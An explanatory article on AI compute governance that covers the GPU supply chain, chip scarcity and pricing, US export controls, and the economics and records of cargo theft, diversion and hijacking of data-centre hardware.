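# GPU scarcity, theft and hijacking, and the security of installed compute in AI governance

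## Data-centre GPUs, their supply chain and compute governance

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. Nvidia is the largest seller. Google and Amazon design their own AI processors, which count as the same kind of chip for governance purposes. Governments care who holds these chips because training a leading AI model requires a great many of them. Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting this processing capacity, known as compute. It becomes harder when chips go missing, reach buyers the law excludes, or are run by someone other than their owner.

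Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Customers can buy the hardware in three forms. A single card weighs a kilogram or two and fits a slot in an ordinary server. An eight-GPU server is a heavy chassis in which fast links join the chips. A full rack, such as Nvidia's NVL72, is a liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a tonne and whose 72 GPUs work as one machine.

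The form of the hardware affects how easily it can be stolen. One person can carry off a card and use it in almost any server, while a stolen rack needs lifting gear to move it and a building with the right power and plumbing to run it. New sales are moving towards racks. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that most of the world's data centres would run on the rack version of Vera Rubin, the company's newest generation, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Older cards and servers remain in use, however, including those built on the H200, the chip at the centre of recent export policy.

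### From the foundry to the data hall

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. According to a November 2026 Nvidia announcement about its suppliers, the Taiwanese company TSMC forms the circuits for Vera Rubin on silicon wafers, using its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a shared base. Amkor and SPIL provide further packaging capacity. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make substrates, the small boards that carry power and signals into the finished package, and Foxconn assembles GPU and networking systems.

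Up to this point, a few large firms working to Nvidia's orders have held the chip, and an outsider would have little use for a half-finished part. After that, chips reach customers by different routes, several of which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy from resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world. Resellers usually get their stock from one of a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Freight carriers hold the goods between companies, and warehouses may also hold them before they reach the data hall.

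Each handover produces records: an air waybill or bill of lading that describes the shipment and the parties to it, the carrier's tracking data, and the warehouse's receiving report and inventory log. Exporters or their freight forwarders also file shipment details electronically with the US government. An auditor can cross-check these records. But because people forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, Avellar and Grunewald expect paper checks to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

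Physical custody looks weakest during shipping and storage, when the chip is complete, useful to any buyer, and switched off. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to servers at known places, but this reveals little until the chip is installed and running. During the journey, the owner has to rely on the carrier, the warehouse and their records.

Legal custody weakens after the first resale. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does next unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. But warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and US export law continues to bind the foreign firm that now owns the hardware. To enforce that law, an investigator needs the firm's records and perhaps a visit to its premises, which Avellar and Grunewald think may be impractical without a formal arrangement between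 the two governments.

Some chips are more exposed to this risk than others. According to the StatementDog transcript, hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest clouds, accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. The remaining $40 billion came from a much more varied group, including industrial companies, other enterprises and neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs). Purchases in that group are more likely to pass through intermediaries.

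The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, holds the quantities and end users listed in licence applications and export filings. These records show what companies have shipped over time, but not what is installed in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

### Why supply lags demand

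Nvidia's customers want more chips than it can deliver. In August 2026 the company said customers' forecasts implied growth of about 100% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but supply would allow only about 70%. That would leave about 15% of demand unfilled (170 delivered for every 200 wanted). Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to roughly 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*), which would reduce the unfilled share to about 12.5% if demand has not changed. These figures are in dollars and part of the growth comes from price rises, so the shortage measured in chips could be larger or smaller. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

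Memory is the constraint with the clearest evidence. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions" and lowered the company's expected profit margins because of them. Nvidia's commitments to buy supply and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion, and Gerut (*Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026) attributed the increase to memory costs. By November, Shilov (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026) put the commitments at $390 billion, apparently on the same measure. According to Howell (*Beyond the Memory Cycle*, 2026), AI demand for high-bandwidth memory has created shortages across industries.

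Packaging was also in short supply in the summer of 2026. In early July, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported that Nvidia and other chip companies could not get enough supply because TSMC's CoWoS lines and its most advanced fabrication processes were both tight. By the end of the month, the shortage had spread to older kinds of factory and outside packaging firms, which were raising their prices (Chen, 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*). New capacity takes years to arrive. Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, but it expects to start production only in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028.

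Finished chips also need a data centre to run in, and Huang said that land, power and the building shell were often two or three years away. A site's power supply is hard to enlarge, so operators have a reason to fill the site with the newest hardware, which does more work per megawatt. This concentrates demand on the products that are hardest to get.

Multi-year orders settle in advance who gets the chips. They do not reduce the total supply, and may increase it by giving suppliers confidence to build. Amazon's cloud division is to install 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs between the second half of 2026 and mid-2028, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute. Kerravala noted that Nvidia's own agreements with its suppliers run to the end of the decade. A newcomer without a multi-year contract has to wait or look elsewhere.

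A shortage of any one of these is enough to delay a working GPU, but it is less certain which is the tightest constraint. When an analyst asked Huang to rank them, he said the entire supply chain was "challenged". Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that only supply holds it back, so its account deserves some caution, although the reporting on memory and packaging supports it. On the 2026 evidence, memory is probably the tightest constraint on chips now in production, with packaging close behind, while power does more to limit how much capacity operators can open in the years ahead.

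### Why chips attract regulators

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone with access to an algorithm or a dataset can copy it, but chips are physical. Large numbers of them fill buildings and draw enough power for outsiders to detect them. An inspector can count them and work out how much computation they could perform. They are also excludable, meaning that whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it. Very few firms make them, so a government can apply a rule in only a few places. Governments can use these properties to learn who is able to train large models, influence who gets computing capacity, and enforce restrictions by withholding it.

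Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59. Belfield also sees the chip shortage as a source of leverage, since a government could make access to scarce chips conditional on accepting oversight.

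The argument has limits, some of which Belfield acknowledges. It assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more compute in large, visible sites. Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken it. Chip making is also much more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia's revenue from customers other than hyperscalers grew by 138% in the year to July 2026, and the company expected its neocloud partners to go from about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. Finding every owner of a few thousand GPUs is therefore becoming more work for regulators, even though they can still find TSMC easily.

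### US export controls since 2022

The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, when BIS required a licence to send China processors above set limits on computing performance and on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia made versions with slower links between chips for the Chinese market, and a year later BIS rewrote the limits to cover them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to much of the world. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explained that certain allies and partners could buy without a licence. For many other countries, BIS would presume approval until a country's total reached its allocation, then refuse further applications. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, still faced a presumption of denial. In May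 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It then made narrower decisions about particular chips and countries. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that on 13 January 2026 BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review for China, on condition that the exports do not reduce the production capacity available to US customers and that an independent US laboratory tests the product. The rules also bar military use and cap China's imports at half the volume sold to US customers, Newsday (2026) reported. The change does not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. Sales have been small, at less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. In July 2026 BIS also approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies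 to receive AI chips there without a licence.

### Cargo theft, diversion and hijacking

Export licences and factory counts both depend on chips staying with the people named in the records. That can fail in three ways, and two questions are enough to tell them apart.

| Loss | Did the hardware move? | Did the taker pay the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo theft | Yes | No |
| Diversion | Yes | Yes |
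| Hijacking | No | No |

In cargo theft, thieves steal hardware from a truck, warehouse or carrier. In diversion, someone buys chips lawfully, then the buyer or a later holder transfers them to a place, user or use that export law forbids. Diversion across a border is smuggling. In hijacking, an intruder runs work on someone else's machines without removing them from their racks.

Cargo theft, diversion after sale and hijacking also differ in how likely they are to be reported. The victim of a cargo theft has good reason to call the police and the insurer. A seller whose chips are diverted after the sale has already been paid and may never learn what happened, or may prefer not to ask. The owner of a hijacked server can inspect the data hall, find every serial number in place, and still not know who is using the server.

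The remaining case is ordinary cloud rental, in which the hardware stays where it is and the user pays for access. A company that cannot import restricted chips may still be able to rent them in a third country. BIS issued a rule on this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026.

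## How scarcity and price create an incentive to steal

Thieves, smugglers and hijackers all respond to prices, though not to the same ones. Someone who robs a truck needs to know what a buyer will pay for the hardware. A smuggler looks at the gap between the price in one country and the price in another, and a hijacker at what the same computing time would cost to rent. Press reports tend to offer one large number for all of these, so it helps to separate four quantities:

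- The lawful price is what an authorised buyer pays for a chip or server.
- The scarcity premium is the part of a price or rent that exists because demand exceeds supply.
- The export premium is the extra price a chip fetches where export law forbids its sale.
- Value per kilogram determines how much money a crew can load into a van.

### Lawful prices, rents and the scarcity premium

Most late-2026 price reports concern a server with eight B300s, the top chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In October 2026, *倒卖B300*, an investigation of the resale trade by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), put the server's US ex-factory price at about $550,000, or roughly $69,000 per GPU. In June, *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, gave a US price of about $400,000. Higher memory prices may explain part of the difference, or the two figures may describe different configurations.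 The calculations below use the October figure.

A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026, according to an index run by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The H100, from the preceding Hopper generation, rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*).

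The EconoTimes reading for the B300 was $10.85, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's. Gaps like this are common because GPU rental has no central market and each index samples different deals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October, one index of completed H100 transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. A single index tracks changes in rents fairly well, but it is a poor estimate of what a particular machine would earn.

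The scarcity premium can't be observed directly, because no one knows what a chip would cost if there were enough of them, but changes in rent give a rough idea of its size. Liquid Compute's index put the B300's hourly rent at $4.55 a year earlier. The rent has since risen by 58%, even though the chip has aged and Nvidia has begun shipping its successor. Computing hardware normally gets cheaper with age, so at least $2.64 of the current hourly rent probably reflects tighter supply. The full premium is larger if chips were already short in 2025. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose over the same year while the price of AI tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) fell, which suggests a hardware shortage rather than a general rise in the price of AI.

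Long delivery times also make a server that is available immediately more valuable. New B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive in late November, according to Taiwanese supply-chain reporting that Stan cited. Over that period, a server already delivered could earn between $250,000 and $390,000 if all eight GPUs ran constantly at $7.19 an hour. This is an upper limit on the value of skipping the queue, since it ignores power, hosting and idle time, but it is still large compared with the $550,000 price of a server. A thief selling inside the United States can exploit the delay, because a company facing a nine-month wait may not ask many questions about a server it can get now.

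### The export premium

In early December 2026, a B300 server cost $3 million in China, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). That was about 5.5 times the ex-factory price, an export premium of roughly $2.45 million per server. A week earlier, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million and a markup of five to six times over US prices. The price had been $2.8 million on 9 November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

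The premium was much smaller until recently. In early 2025, distributors told reporters that an eight-GPU Blackwell server could sell for over $600,000 in China, according to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*. Chinese dealers told the Financial Times that the B300 price had been 4 million yuan around the start of 2026, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026).

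| Date | Price in China, eight-GPU Blackwell server | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | over $600,000 | ARPU |
| Around January 2026 | 4 million yuan (about $0.6 million) | TechNews |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 财经杂志 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 快科技 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 财经杂志 |
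| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | $3.0 million | 方 |

US controls on advanced chips date from 2022, so they alone cannot explain a premium that appeared mostly in 2026. Controls add little to the price when buyers can easily get around them. In 2024, Chinese data centres were even charging less than American ones for access to banned Nvidia chips, as GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* described.

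Enforcement tightened in 2026. 快科技 attributed the June price mainly to US action against indirect shipping routes, and *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) also cited a customs freeze. Worldwide scarcity accounts for a smaller share of the increase. If the Chinese price had risen only 58%, as B300 rents did, the server that cost 4 million yuan in January would have cost less than $1 million by November.

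The premium also applies to old hardware. James found that servers built on the A100, a chip about five years old, had tripled in price in China and were selling for up to $82,000. According to 方, Shenzhen resellers told reporters in December that B300 servers had sold out and that buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to take the H200, H100 or A100. An export ban can therefore make a server worth stealing even after its owner has stopped considering it valuable.

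These are mostly asking prices, which a seller can quote without having any stock. The resale market 财经杂志 described in Shenzhen was full of people with nothing to sell. One middleman went to a hotel where a B300 owner was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 other middlemen waiting outside. He hoped for a commission of about $5,000 per server, a tiny share of the price, but did not complete a sale in two months. One seller would sell a single server only if the buyer also signed for eight more to be delivered later, and one would-be buyer sent fake bank records. Several outlets report a premium, so it is real, but the highest figures probably overstate what most buyers pay and greatly overstate what the original supplier receives.

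### Value per kilogram

An eight-GPU server weighs roughly 140 kilograms, so it is worth about $3,900 per kilogram at the lawful price and about $21,000 per kilogram at the December price in China. Two people with a trolley can move one, and a small van can carry several.

Racks hold more value but are harder to take. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in November 2026 that a company had pledged Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai site, including a GB300 rack, as security for a $14 million loan. If the rack, which weighs about 1.4 tonnes, accounts for most of that sum, it is worth around $10,000 per kilogram. A loan is not a sale price, and lenders usually advance less than they think the collateral is worth. Still, the loan suggests that a lender in China expected to be able to resell restricted hardware if the borrower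 defaulted.

Ordinary freight is worth much less than AI servers. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a trailer holding $300,000 of stolen copper wire, which investigators recovered near Chicago in June 2026. A single B300 server sells lawfully for more than that. High value per kilogram makes a theft easier to carry out, because the crew needs fewer vehicles, less storage and less time at the scene, but it doesn't help them find a buyer.

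### A simple model of the thief's gain

The model here is the author's own simplification. A thief's expected gain, G, is

G = (1 − p)bV − C − pL

where V is the lawful value of the load, b is the fraction of that value the thief can sell it for, p is the chance of being caught, C is the cost of doing the job and L is the penalty expressed in money. Capture hurts the thief in two ways, since it brings the penalty and also takes away the goods.

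A load of about 21 B300 servers has a lawful value of $11.4 million. This example uses illustrative guesses of 0.2 for p and $0.3 million for C. If b is 0.5, a successful theft brings in $5.7 million. Multiplying that by the 0.8 chance of success and subtracting C leaves $4.26 million, so theft pays unless the penalty is equivalent to a loss of more than about $21 million for the thief. If b is 1.2, the same calculation leaves $10.64 million, and the penalty would have to exceed about $53 million.

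For most stolen goods, b (the thief's proceeds divided by the lawful price) stays well below 1, because the buyer could buy lawfully instead. An export ban removes that option for some buyers. We can write b as s × m, where m is the final black-market price divided by the lawful price and s is the thief's share of that final price. With m at 5.5, as in December 2026, the thief needs only 22% of the final price for b to reach 1.2, and 9% for b to reach 0.5. Given the layers of middlemen in Shenzhen, 22% may be optimistic for a crew in California with no contacts in China, but it looks more plausible for an organised group that controls its own shipping.

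Other factors also lower b. 快科技 reported that Nvidia warned it would not service or provide technical support for B300 systems diverted to restricted places. If servers are stolen, the owner can also circulate their serial numbers, which a careful buyer would check.

The table shows how the expected gain on the $11.4 million load responds to deterrence, starting from a penalty worth $5 million.

| Assumptions | Gain at b = 0.5 | Gain at b = 1.2 |
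|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, L = $5 million | $3.3 million | $9.6 million |
| Penalty doubled to $10 million | $2.3 million | $8.6 million |
| Chance of capture doubled to 0.4 | $1.1 million | $5.9 million |

Doubling the chance of capture reduces the expected gain from theft more than doubling the penalty does, because the thief also loses the load more often. Even so, with L at $5 million, theft remains profitable until the thief expects to be caught about half the time at b = 0.5, or 72% of the time at b = 1.2. Few freight crimes are likely to carry such a high risk of capture.

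The model treats the thief as one person, which is often wrong. A hired driver may risk arrest for a small fee while the organiser keeps most of the proceeds and runs much less risk, so the true p for the organiser, who decides whether to steal, could be far below 0.2. The model also leaves out other targets. A crew will steal GPUs only if it expects to gain more than it would from an easier load.

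Diversion is one alternative to theft. Anyone who can buy a B300 server for $550,000 and resell it in China earns the export premium without stealing. A thief's only advantage is not having to pay the $550,000, and that doesn't grow when the Chinese price rises. A large export premium is therefore mainly a reason to divert chips. It becomes a stronger reason to steal them when lawful purchase gets harder for would-be smugglers.

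### What a hijack is worth

A hijacker steals computing time, which can be valued by multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours used and the hourly rent. Using 64 GPUs for 14 days takes 64 × 14 × 24 = 21,504 GPU-hours. At Liquid Compute's figure of $7.19 an hour for a B300, that time is worth about $155,000. It is worth about $233,000 at EconoTimes' figure of $10.85, and about $63,000 if the GPUs are H100s at $2.95.

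Two weeks' use of the 64 B300s is worth roughly 3.5% of the approximately $4.4 million they would cost to buy. A hijacker would have to run a B300 server without interruption for about 13 months to take computing time worth its ex-factory price. But the hijacker needs no truck or warehouse and can attack from another country, which lowers both C and p. A hijacker who wants to use the time directly also doesn't need to find a buyer.

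Scarcity raises the return on hijacking immediately, because rents respond faster than hardware prices set by long contracts. The two-week job would have been worth about $98,000 at November 2025 rents. Even today's US rent understates the value of hijacked compute to someone barred from the rental market by export law, because their alternative may be to pay more in China or go without.

### Does scarcity cause theft?

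These sums show that theft can be profitable, but it is harder to establish that scarcity causes it. Scarcity leads to theft only if it raises the price of chips, thieves can sell at that higher price, they then choose chips over other cargo, and better guarding doesn't cancel the effect.

The rise in GPU rental prices over the past year strongly supports the claim that shortages raise prices. The link between higher prices and what a thief earns is weaker, for the reasons already given about middlemen, support and serial numbers. A shortage inside the United States probably helps a thief less than an export ban does, because domestic buyers can wait for a lawful delivery and risk losing a stolen server if its owner traces it.

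People who argue that scarcity and high prices lead thieves to target chips often cite a 2021 theft of graphics cards from a truck. The truck was travelling from San Francisco to a Southern California distribution centre owned by EVGA, which made cards using Nvidia's chips. The stolen cards were worth between $330 and $1,960 each (Morris, 2021, *Thieves steal truckload of hard-to-find Nvidia graphics cards*). Supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners had made such cards hard to find. Notebookcheck's *Thief steals GPUs worth over $11,000* (2026) compared the 2021 theft to a shop theft in South Korea in February 2026, when desktop cards were again selling above their list prices.

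Two thefts during two shortages do not show that shortage was the cause, though the timing fits. Notebookcheck assumed the price motive in the Korean case and had no statement from the thief. Journalists are also more likely to write about stolen graphics cards when readers cannot buy any. After the 2021 theft, EVGA refused warranty service on the stolen cards, which would have made them less attractive to resale buyers who checked.

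Across all types of cargo, the average value of a theft rose from around $200,000 in 2024 to nearly $275,000 in 2025, while the number of thefts fell, according to figures from the data firm Verisk CargoNet that Rogelberg reported in July 2026. This would fit with thieves becoming more selective, but the early 2026 figures do not clearly continue the trend. Dividing total losses by the number of thefts gives about $202,000 for 2025 and $172,000 for the first quarter of 2026. (The 2025 result is below CargoNet's own average, probably because some thefts have no recorded value.) Electronics made up 22% of thefts in 2025, so most cargo thefts did not involve GPUs.

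David Warrick of Overhaul, a company that manages freight risk, told Rogelberg that organised groups were targeting AI hardware for sale in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Warrick presumably sees many cases, but Overhaul also sells protection against such thefts. The public evidence is mixed. The equipment recovered near Chicago included copper, and a truck robbed in Nevada in July 2025 carried Apple products along with semiconductors. Thieves have long favoured goods that are small and easy to resell, and they could be targeting AI hardware for the same reason, regardless of the shortage.

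Weak freight security, rather than high prices, could explain GPU thefts. In April 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were breaking into shipping companies' systems and impersonating legitimate businesses to reroute loads. A group that can pose as a haulier can steal whatever is on the truck, and may know little about GPU prices. Higher chip prices can also deter theft by giving shippers more reason to pay for tracking and identity checks, which make theft harder and capture more likely.

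This evidence suggests that scarcity influences what thieves take more than how often they steal. A stronger test would track thefts of GPUs and of similarly priced electronics that face no export ban, and see whether GPU thefts rise faster when the Chinese premium jumps. The price series for this test now exists, but there is no theft series that separates GPUs from other electronics.

### When policy creates the scarcity

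Governments can create shortages deliberately. A US rule of 16 November 2026, for example, requires data centres in several countries to get a licence to buy advanced American chips if they supply substantial computing power to Chinese customers. The rule split the market in two. B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, 方 reported, while Liquid Compute's index fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November.

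Much of the surplus came from data centres built or equipped to serve China. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers offered thousands of B300s, and that one told the marketplace GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. Asian operators with spare capacity looked for American tenants. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

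The shortage does not seem to be over. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that index companies saw a single dip after the rule and no loss of demand. One of them, Ornn, put the price of the B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis reported a rise from $5.52 to $6.62 for the same chip. The head of one neocloud estimated that perhaps a gigawatt of capacity would return to the market, which he considered too little to cause a serious glut.

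Anyone trying to keep track of chips has to follow resales as well as prices. Chips in known data centres went up for sale in large numbers, and each resale could pass them to someone unknown to the authorities. The sellers had a reason to act quickly, and the buyers willing to pay the most were the ones the rule was meant to exclude. A tighter control can therefore increase the number of chips changing hands and raise the reward for diverting them.

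A cap on chip production would change a different term in the model, raising V for everybody. If it doubled the value of the $11.4 million load, theft at b = 0.5 would pay unless the penalty exceeded about $44 million, up from $21 million. Owners would also have more to lose, and so more reason to guard their chips. An export ban raises the thief's proceeds without raising the owner's loss, so owners are less likely to increase security to match.

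How a pause on AI development would affect the incentive to steal chips depends on what it stopped. A halt to chip production would work like a severe cap. A ban on large training runs could reduce lawful demand, leaving chips idle and cheap for most users but more valuable to a developer who meant to break the ban. The lawful market price would then be a poor guide to what that developer would pay.

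Critics can fairly object that controls of this kind make crime more profitable, but there are two good replies. First, a high premium is partly a sign that the controls are working. At December prices, $3 million buys one B300 server in China and five in the United States. In 2024, when renting banned chips was cheaper in China than in the United States, smuggling was less profitable because the controls were less effective. Second, enforcement can reduce s, the thief's share, even as it raises m, because every extra shipping route, bribe and middleman takes a cut before the thief is paid. Whether b rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, and no available price series records what thieves receive.

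A government could also shrink the export premium by allowing some chip sales. Licensed sales of the H200 let Chinese companies meet part of their demand lawfully, although sales have been too small so far to have much effect. President Trump has reportedly said that Blackwell sales to China might become possible in two or three years, once newer hardware is available. Chinese technology companies are also moving some of their 2027 budgets to domestic chips. Either development could wipe out much of the premium, which makes hoarding stolen B300s a risky investment. But allowing sales partly defeats the purpose of the export controls, since a lawfully exported chip adds to Chinese computing capacity just as a smuggled one does.

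General abundance would reduce the incentive to steal without that trade-off between theft and access for an excluded country. If Nvidia could fill every order promptly, the scarcity premium would disappear and stolen servers would have to compete with new ones. Regulators would then have to deal with far more chips, including old ones that owners sell cheaply or store carelessly. These old chips may be worth little to an ordinary thief, but a developer trying to build computing capacity in secret could still use them, and low prices would make the attempt affordable.

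## Theft from trucks and warehouses

Verisk CargoNet tracks reported cargo theft in the United States and Canada across all types of freight. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) reports 3,594 incidents for 2025, including 2,646 confirmed cargo thefts. The number of incidents was about the same as in 2024, but estimated losses rose by 60% to nearly $725 million, and the average value of a theft rose by 36% to nearly $275,000.

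That trend did not clearly continue in the first quarter of 2026, but it did in the second and third. The table's first-quarter figures come from Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026), and its second-quarter figures come from Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026). The third-quarter incident count comes from Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026), and the third-quarter losses come from Guthrie's *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (2026). The last column divides losses by incidents.

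| Period | Incidents, all cargo | Estimated losses | Losses per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 3,594 | $725 million | $202,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 767 | $131.6 million | $172,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 677 | $304.6 million | $450,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 547 | $230.1 million | $421,000 |

CargoNet raises its totals as late reports arrive. By November it had counted 2,072 incidents and $718.9 million in losses for the first nine months, almost as much as in all of 2025. A few very large thefts account for much of the increase. Nineteen thefts in the third quarter were worth $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier. Claims Journal reported that many of them involved high-value electronics and data-centre materials.

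This count misses many thefts. Techstrong.it noted that police may record a stolen load as vehicle theft or property crime because the United States has no single national category for cargo theft. Wider estimates are so much higher that they can't be measuring the same thing. Ma (2026), in *Cargo theft costs U.S. trucking $18 million a day*, cited a trucking research institute's figure of up to $6.6 billion a year. In Senate testimony, Lemm (2025) cited both CargoNet's estimate of about $450 million for 2024 and the National Insurance Crime Bureau's range of $15 billion to $35 billion.

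### The share that is AI hardware

Neither CargoNet nor the freight-risk company Overhaul publishes a separate figure for stolen GPUs. In its closest category, computers and accessories, CargoNet recorded 20 incidents in the third quarter of 2026, or 3.7% of its total, down from 24 a year earlier. Overhaul's report for the same quarter put electronics at 23.3% of 629 US incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *Despite Slight Drop in Q3, Cargo Theft Triples at Truck Stops* (2026). That is about 147 thefts, while CargoNet counted 46 electronics thefts across the United States and Canada. The two firms evidently collect or classify incidents differently, so a percentage from one is a poor guide to the other's total.

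AI hardware makes up a larger share of cargo theft losses than of incidents. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an October 2026 NBC report that thefts of AI data-centre equipment in transit had cost over $100 million since June. Losses recorded by CargoNet for all cargo averaged about $89 million a month from April to September. If that rate held through October, AI equipment made up roughly a fifth of the value stolen from June to October. This is a loose estimate because the two figures come from different lists of thefts.

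Fortune's larger figure of $150 million covers a longer period, because it is Overhaul's total for AI equipment since the company began tracking such losses (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). Overhaul also reported that the number of AI-related thefts had risen by 34% since 2024 and the value stolen by more than 110%. The NBC and Overhaul totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some thefts twice.

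Reports disagree about what another figure, $111 million, covers. FreightWaves, a trade publication, used it for data-centre freight stolen across several shipments, but Carrier Atlas' *$111M Semiconductor Heist Used Escort Cutoff, Fake Reroutes* presented it as a single theft. A total for several shipments is more plausible, because a single theft of that size would be almost three times the largest other load reported in 2026.

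All these sums include memory, network switches and cooling equipment as well as GPUs. They are also small compared with the overall trade, since $150 million is about 0.14% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

### Individual thefts

In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a warehouse in Burlingame, California, one day before the chips were due to be delivered to the server builder Supermicro in San Jose. Accounts of the arrests differ. Briefly's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* reports that six men from Southern California are accused of this theft. Briefly's *As Bay Area tech companies rake in billions* lists the charges as conspiracy to commit two others, an attempted theft from a trailer in Fremont and the theft of $100,000 of Apple watches in Ohio. The authorities may suspect the crew of the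 Nvidia theft but not have charged anyone with it. Police in Fremont and Union City investigated separate burglaries in 2025 involving more than $7.5 million of Nvidia products, which are easy to confuse with the Burlingame theft because the sums are similar.

A thief drove into a warehouse car park in Reno, Nevada, after midnight on 3 July 2025, hitched a loaded trailer to his truck and left within 14 minutes. FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada* put the load at about $15 million. The police report listed $9.5 million of Apple products and $6 million of AMD chips, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in the forum post *How cargo thieves are stealing millions of dollars in tech hardware* (mahatmakanejeeves, 2026). A detective found the trailer's tracking device in the dirt beside a motorway, and police found the empty trailer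 in California two weeks later. The goods were still missing in March 2026.

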